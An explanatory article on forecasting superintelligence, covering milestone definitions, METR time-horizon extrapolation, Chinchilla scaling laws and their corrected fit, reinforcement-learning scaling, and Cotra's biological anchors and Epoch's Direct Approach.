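# Forecasting superintelligence from scaling laws and AI task time horizons

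## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and forecasters disagree about when anyone will. Many forecasts that put it only a few years away rest on two measured trends. Language models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, keeps doubling. Forecasters extend one or both trends to the point where AI could do the work of AI researchers. They then argue that automated research would lead to superintelligence.

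The best-known statement of this argument is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. One of its contributors summarized it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research itself, the resulting "intelligence explosion" passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The group later changed its forecast to later dates, and has since moved them earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

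### Training, loss, benchmarks and agents

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it on text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and a training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Through this process, the model learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody programmed into it, to the extent that they help it predict text.

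Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that followed, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and developers average this over a large body of text. A model that gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3 on that word. At one in two the loss is 0.69, and at certainty it would be zero. No model can reach an average loss of zero, because people's writing is not fully predictable.

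Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. It rises with model size, because larger models need more operations per word, and with the amount of text processed. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts the loss from model size, data and compute. Developers also find better algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters multiply the growth in compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get the growth in effective compute. For example, four times the compute, used three times as efficiently, gives twelve times the effective compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year.

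After training a model to predict text, developers have it attempt tasks, such as programming problems, and reinforce whatever led to success. Loss on ordinary text does not measure what this second stage adds, which is one reason to measure ability directly as well.

A benchmark measures what AI models can do, using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Most benchmarks soon stop being useful, because once models solve nearly every task, the score has little room to rise. A score of 90% also tells readers little about how close a model is to doing a person's job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to address both problems by timing skilled people on the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used tasks that ranged from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script to an eight-hour job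 of making a trading simulator run thirty times faster. Between these was an hour's work on a data-conversion script.

A bare model only turns text into more text, so it cannot do the eight-hour job. An agent, which is a model plus a scaffold, can attempt it. The scaffold is software that gives the model tools and manages a loop in which the model issues a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR's fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the human's working time, not the agent's, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from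 software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can do anything a person can do in two hours.

### Four milestones

"Human-level AI" is too vague a milestone to forecast a date for, so forecasters have split it into narrower ones. The four that matter most here can each be tested, at least in principle.

An **Automated Coder (AC)** is an AI that codes well enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the exact test. If the AI replaced every human coder at a present-day company and used 5% of the company's compute, the work would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. An AC can therefore be worse than people at some coding tasks if it makes up the difference on others. Older forecasts used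 a much harder milestone, the superhuman coder, so their dates are not interchangeable with dates for an AC. For that milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) required thirty times as many agents as the company has researchers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder.

A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** is AI for which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. It differs from an AC in having research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. A system without that skill might implement any experiment overnight without bugs but, given fifty ideas and enough chips to test five, choose worse than a senior researcher would. A company using it could let its engineers go but would still keep its scientists. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a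 gap of this kind because it is easy to check whether code passes its tests but hard to check whether a research result matters, so developers have less to train research taste on. They still gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would also be a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one.

A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or beats the leading human experts in virtually every kind of cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's test is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. AI research happens mostly in code, text and numbers, so a SAR could fall short of TED-AI. It might run an entire research programme and still misread floor plans or lose track of who did what in a video. Ryan Greenblatt defines a similar milestone in *A breakdown of AI capability levels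 focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024) and gives vision as an example of a weakness that an AI might have to overcome between the two levels.

**Superintelligence** is a higher bar than TED-AI, which could match the best tax lawyer and the best structural engineer without being much better than either. The AI Futures Project requires the gap between the AI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's skill varies around the average). If the best professional is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence must be nine above it. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it needs a tenth of the time or less. An AI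 could meet the AI Futures Project's definition and not theirs, so two forecasters who give different dates for "superintelligence" may be using different definitions.

### The seven premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. Lower loss brings greater ability at useful tasks.
3. Compute and algorithms will keep improving.
4. The time horizon will keep doubling.
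5. Horizons on benchmarks reflect what AI can do in real work.
6. At some horizon, AI can do AI research.
7. Automated research speeds up progress until it reaches superintelligence.

Forecasts from compute start with premises 1 to 3, which together imply that models will get better every year. These premises do not give a date, because scaling laws do not identify the point at which a model can do research. The forecaster has to estimate separately how much effective compute would be enough, which is a counterpart to premise 6. Earlier forecasters based this estimate on the human brain. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

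The horizon-based version needs premises 4 to 6 instead. It does not strictly need loss, so someone who thinks loss is a poor guide to ability can still extrapolate from METR's measurements. But it depends on premise 3 more than it appears to, because horizons grew while companies were rapidly adding chips and researchers. The AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production, investment and energy among the factors that could slow the trend.

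Both versions of the argument lead to automated AI research, and from there both depend on premise 7. Some forecasters combine the two versions earlier. The AI Futures Model, for example, uses the horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, then projects when a leading company will have that much. This estimate uses measurements of actual AI systems instead of a comparison with the brain, but it is subject to every doubt about what the horizons mean.

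Some objections therefore affect only one version of the argument. If benchmark tasks are too tidy to represent real work, premise 5 fails but the brain-based forecast is unaffected. Both versions are undermined if automated researchers would stall because they lacked chips for their experiments. Agreement between the two versions is also weaker evidence than it looks, since growing compute drives both trends.

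Premise 7 has the least data behind it. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, the first systems that fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed stock of computers. The analysis treats limited compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model as major obstacles, but ones with plausible ways around them. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the acceleration fades until more compute is available.

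Most of the premises can also be partly wrong. If horizons double every seven months rather than every four, the argument still holds but gives a later date. But if no horizon, however long, is enough for research, the horizon-based version gives no date.

### From a trend to a date

The arithmetic is simple:

number of doublings = log₂(target ÷ current value)

time needed = number of doublings × doubling time

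Suppose the horizon is one hour and the target is eight hours. The horizon must double three times, from one hour to two, then four, then eight, which matches log₂ 8 = 3. If each doubling takes six months, the target is 18 months away.

Kwa and colleagues measured a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and a doubling time of about seven months. Their target was one month of full-time work, or 167 hours, which is 91 times as long. Reaching it takes 6.5 doublings, and at that rate they would take just under four years, until early 2029. Kwa and colleagues published a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031. Growth in effective compute is easier to count in factors of ten. If it grows tenfold a year, a target that needs a thousand times today's amount is three years away.

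The formula only estimates when AI will reach a given time horizon. To get a date for superintelligence, a forecaster must choose a horizon that represents automated coding or research, then add the time from there to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence was about one year, with wide error margins.

So a date needs a starting value, a growth rate and a target. For the first two, the latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, who reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the formula gives these dates:

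| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| One hundred work-years | 12.9 | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2034 |

Even the starting value is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at almost any doubling time in use. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, a difference of more than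 four doublings.

Forecasters disagree about which years to use when fitting the growth rate and about whether the doubling time stays constant, as the formula assumes. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the project's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The shape of the curve can affect a forecast far more than a revision of that size. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model because a single parameter, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

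The target is the least settled of the three. Kokotajlo has asked whether an Automated Coder would need a one-month horizon at 80% reliability or a hundred-year one. Those two horizons are about ten doublings apart. The starting horizon and the target must also use the same reliability level. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a forecast that starts from a 50% horizon and aims at an 80% target leaves out two or more doublings.

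By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, because they were less unsure what value it would have to reach. The same formula applies, but the quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These give 4.2 doublings and a date of May 2028. Most of the uncertainty is now in the starting value. An internal Anthropic survey had found an average uplift of 4, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, figures that METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A starting uplift of 4 moves the date to September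 2027, and one of 1.2 moves it to May 2029.

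## Scaling laws and what falling loss says about ability

Premise 1, that loss falls predictably as compute grows, has more evidence than the other six. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They plotted loss against model size, data and compute on logarithmic axes, and the points lay close to straight lines. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, and ten times the compute, if used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. The lines showed no visible bend over more than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that they would have to flatten eventually, because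 loss cannot reach zero.

Scaling laws let a company train some small models, draw a line through their losses and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice, which turned out to be wrong, on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to a model shrink during training. The earlier experiments had used the same schedule for every model, which made runs on less text look worse than they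 needed to.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their answer with a full-size training run. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

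Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from a model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two penalties shrink, while A and B set how large they are to begin with. Compute enters through the approximation C ≈ 6ND: running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more.

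The five constants must be estimated from data, and the first published values were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a chart, then refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
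| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original fit had looked suspect because its error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, and because its formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. The corrected constants recommend about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the team's other two methods. The correction did not change the rule that model and data should grow together.

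### What ten times the compute buys

With the corrected constants, the predicted loss for a model of Chinchilla's size and data is

1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Multiplying both N and D by √10, or about 3.16, uses ten times the compute. This reduces the two penalties to 0.0546 and 0.0493, and the loss to 1.921. Another tenfold increase in compute gives the last row below. The final column converts each loss L into e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next token.

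| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 15.2% |

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the total loss by 2.7%, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by less. However, each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, which is the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss that scaling can reach. Nobody knows exactly what that minimum is. Chinchilla's reducible loss was 0.23 under the original constants and 0.16 under the corrected ones. The formula is therefore better at predicting the loss of the next training run than the lowest loss that scaling can reach.

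Recent runs show a similar pattern of shrinking gains. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports losses from four of the startup's own training runs, each with about ten times the compute of the last. On private code the models had not seen, the loss fell from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, 0.202 and then 0.194. Magic also matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Better methods can evidently lower the whole curve of loss against compute, which is why forecasters count effective compute.

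### Smooth losses and sudden abilities

The table above makes it hard to believe Premise 2, that lower loss brings greater ability. Raising an average probability from 13.9% to 14.6% seems too small a gain to justify spending ten times as much.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of the company's models on a fixed set of text from its codebase that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted as before, those losses correspond to average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. The average probability therefore differs by about ten percentage points between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and a model that does new mathematics. These losses are not comparable with those in the table because the text is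 different.

Part of the explanation is that small improvements compound. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, just under 3% at 0.7, 35% at 0.9, and 74% at 0.97. Someone who measures only whole answers will see a model that seems unable to do the task and then, after more training, usually can.

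Jason Wei and colleagues had collected many such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy at three-digit addition stayed near zero until the models reached about 13 billion parameters, then climbed quickly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, based on how close each answer was to the correct one, scores rose steadily with model size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

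The reply is good, but it settles less than its title suggests. It shows that some underlying quantity improves steadily, so a forecaster who measures it might see a jump coming. The jump still matters to anyone who wants to use the model, because a proof with one false step is invalid and a program that nearly compiles won't run, even if it earns partial credit.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from loss, because loss depends only on the probability of the correct option, while the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 30% has a loss of 1.2 on that answer, whether it gives a wrong option 40% and fails the question or gives no wrong option more than 25% and passes.

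### Predicting scores in two steps

Researchers handle these problems by predicting scores in two steps. They first predict a model's loss on the correct answers to a particular test, using a formula like Chinchilla's. Then they fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a score. The curve is flat near the level of guessing, steep in the middle and flat near the top. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of the tests, including MMLU, the predictions were within two points. The average error across all the tests was four points, so some predictions missed by considerably more.

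Forecasts of what agents can do often don't use loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date with methods that first predict a general measure of ability. One such measure is an Elo rating, as in chess, based on people's preferences between models' answers. The methods that first predict general ability are closer to horizon-based forecasts.

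Both steps need data, and the second needs models that already score above guessing. If every model so far is on the flat part at the bottom, the fit cannot locate the steep part. No existing model can therefore be used to estimate the loss at which superintelligence would appear, and the same holds for earlier milestones until some system gets close to them. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70. No one else at a leading company has come closer to naming such a threshold, but he does not identify a loss at which AI could do a researcher's job. Even a model with a loss of exactly E would only be a perfect predictor of what people write. It would have to know a great deal, but it would not obviously be better at research than any of those people.

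### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

Lower loss may bring more ability, but ability can also rise a lot while loss stays the same, because loss doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining (the text-prediction stage). OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, the later training on tasks.

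o3 is a reasoning model: before it answers, it writes out a chain of working, often a long one. Developers can therefore spend compute in two further ways, on more reinforcement learning during training or on more working for each question at run time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures of ability and found that progress sped up around the time these models arrived on all but one of them. The exception came from a test that allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on.

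The new methods may have brought a single change of pace rather than continuing acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the rate of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, with fairly steady progress before and after. On this reading, each company sped up when it adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale.

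Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on measuring them, mainly with mathematics problems. They fitted this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the amount of compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. (A and B are unrelated to the constants of the same name in the Chinchilla formula.) A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, solves 40% of the problems at C_mid. With ten times that compute it solves 56%, and with a hundred times it solves just under 60%, a further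 gain of about three points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half closely followed the extrapolation. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write out longer reasoning slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling, and a larger model overtook the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. When a curve flattens, a developer can therefore conclude that this model has no more to gain from this recipe, but can conclude little about what the next model could reach. However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues saw gains on other problems too, but they left open how far such gains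 spread and did not study agents that work through long tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord was much more pessimistic in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). Using OpenAI's published charts, he concluded that reinforcement learning would need about 1,000,000 times as much training compute to match the gain from one GPT generation. On a mathematics competition, raising a model's score from around 20% to around 80% took either about 100 times the run-time compute (the compute used to answer each question) or about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning therefore needed twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last, which other researchers had estimated is worth about 1,000 times the run-time compute. Doubling those three factors of ten to six gives Ord's figure.

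Companies could afford the early gains from reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to the total cost of training. Once the two use equal compute, as Ord thought they did for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another factor of ten makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that most further progress would have to come from models working longer on each question, which users pay for every time.

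The argument about cost is simple and hard to refute, but the figure of 1,000,000 is much less well supported. Ord read the slopes off a few charts, mostly from one company and one kind of test, and one chart had no numbers on its compute axis. He then multiplied several rough conversion rates together. The estimate also assumes that the training recipe stays fixed, and Khatri and colleagues had just shown how much the results depend on the recipe.

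### Has pretraining stalled?

Ord was pessimistic partly because he also thought pretraining had already stopped yielding much improvement. Many people in the industry agreed at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts press reports from late 2024 that companies were seeing too little return from larger pretraining runs. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If a much larger model was no better at the work customers paid for, then either scaling had stopped reducing loss or lower loss no longer made models better at that work.

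The models of 2026 make both hard to maintain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, and credits the model to "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That does not show how much pretraining contributed. The loss figures are better evidence because they exclude reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, shows that Anthropic's loss has also kept falling.

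So pretraining still yields gains, but it is much less clear whether it has entered a new and faster regime. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated improvements at once. Such a backlog would produce the same kink in the chart. Over the whole period, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or a little under 0.06 a year. That rate may be safer to extrapolate than either of the two lines.

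The chart also plots loss against dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would have liked to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data. Data may account for much of it. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that, in small experiments with public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. And because OpenAI measures loss on code, putting more code into the training mix could lower the loss without making the model better at much else.

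The most awkward fact for premise 2 is that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 while general measures of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), did not. The ECI is a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. On 5 December 2026, METR researchers suggested that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, as the Swedish news site Techkoll summarized in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but most benchmarks now reward what it achieves over thousands of tokens. A model could therefore improve sharply at prediction while its benchmark scores rise only at the usual pace. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its full reports.

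## Effective compute: forecasts from counting orders of magnitude

Scaling laws contain no dates, so a forecaster who starts from compute has to compare the effective compute the target AI would need with the amount available. The forecast is the year when the available amount reaches the required amount.

The gap between current effective compute and the requirement is usually many orders of magnitude, so a rough estimate of the requirement can be good enough. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two years. An error in the growth rate affects the forecast more, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

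Of three well-known forecasts of this kind, one bases its target on the human brain, one on the loss formula, and one on a comparison between language models and schoolchildren. Their targets are AI that can do research or "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. None of them directly forecasts when superintelligence will arrive.

### Biological anchors

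Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report starts from the brain. Her main calculation goes like this:

1. Judging by how often its synapses fire, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Engineered systems tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so a comparable model would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second. That implies roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, over a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had.
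3. Going by the scaling laws of the time, a model of that size would need about 10¹³ training examples.
4. An example costs more if the model has to work for a long time before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Cotra called this time the effective horizon, which is a different thing from METR's time horizon. It might be a second for predicting a word and months for a scientific project.
5. Multiplying these numbers gives about 10²⁹ FLOP for each second of effective horizon. Cotra's own estimates, which combined whole ranges instead of midpoints, centred on ten times that.

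So with 2020 algorithms, a one-second horizon requires about 10³⁰ FLOP and a twelve-day horizon about 10³⁶. Training GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³. Cotra put 65% of her weight on versions of this calculation with different horizons. She divided most of the rest among three other anchors: the computation in one human lifetime, the information in the human genome, and all the computation animal brains did over evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She reserved 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

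Then she estimated how much compute a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on a single training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. In the median case, a developer could first afford the required compute in 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarizes the spread of her forecast as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about an 80% chance by 2100.

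Critics mostly disputed the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought the brain's computation was weak evidence of how much an AI would need, and he expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers objected most to the treatment of task length in step 4.

The anchors mattered much less than the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of compute. But she had not accounted for training runs getting longer, and she had put algorithmic progress at a factor of about 1.3 a year when it was closer to 3. As a result, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 her assumptions implied. Closing a gap of twelve orders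 of magnitude takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6 and about 12 years at a constant 10.7.

Cotra had warned that she "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate in her forecast, reasoning that progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress toward transformative AI. This correction went in the wrong direction because, as Astral Codex Ten explains, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains, and measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task.

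In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into it, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a partial vindication, since correcting one or two inputs gives a date that looks sensible today. The result is some evidence that the method can track inputs, but not that Cotra's compute requirement was right, because 2030 only matches what many forecasters now believe, and nobody has yet built the kind of AI she was estimating the requirement for. Such models can also be very overconfident. Cotra's gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median, partly because it used single values for growth rates that were very uncertain, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out.

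### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, looked for a requirement that owes nothing to biology. Their starting point is the reducible loss, the part of a model's loss above the floor E in the Chinchilla formula. It has an exact statistical meaning: it is the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell human text from the model's. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure must collect ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. So, roughly,

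tokens the judge must read = 2.2 ÷ reducible loss

Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.157 under the corrected constants, so an ideal judge would need 14 tokens. Because people notice far less than an ideal judge, Epoch AI's researchers guessed that a trained human would need about 53 times as much text, or some 740 tokens, which is a page or two.

The next step is to decide how much text a model must be able to write while passing for a person before that ability would be transformative. Epoch AI used scientific papers as a guide, and an internal poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. To pass for a person over 21,000 tokens, a model would need a reducible loss of about 0.0055, some 28 times lower than Chinchilla's. Reaching that loss takes around 10³⁴ FLOP with the original Chinchilla constants, the ones available in 2023, and around 10³²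 FLOP with the corrected ones. The curve-fitting mistake that Besiroglu later helped to find therefore raised the estimate by two orders of magnitude, or about two years at tenfold growth per year.

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound. If nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must be about as competent as the scientist. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go brilliantly without playing like a human. Developers may therefore be able to reach the same competence with less compute. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) fairly describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold.

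To get dates, Epoch AI lowered the requirement to turn the bound into a central estimate, then combined it with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57% chance of it arriving by 2030. The 10th percentile was 2025 and the 90th was 2084. Epoch said the model did not represent its authors' overall view.

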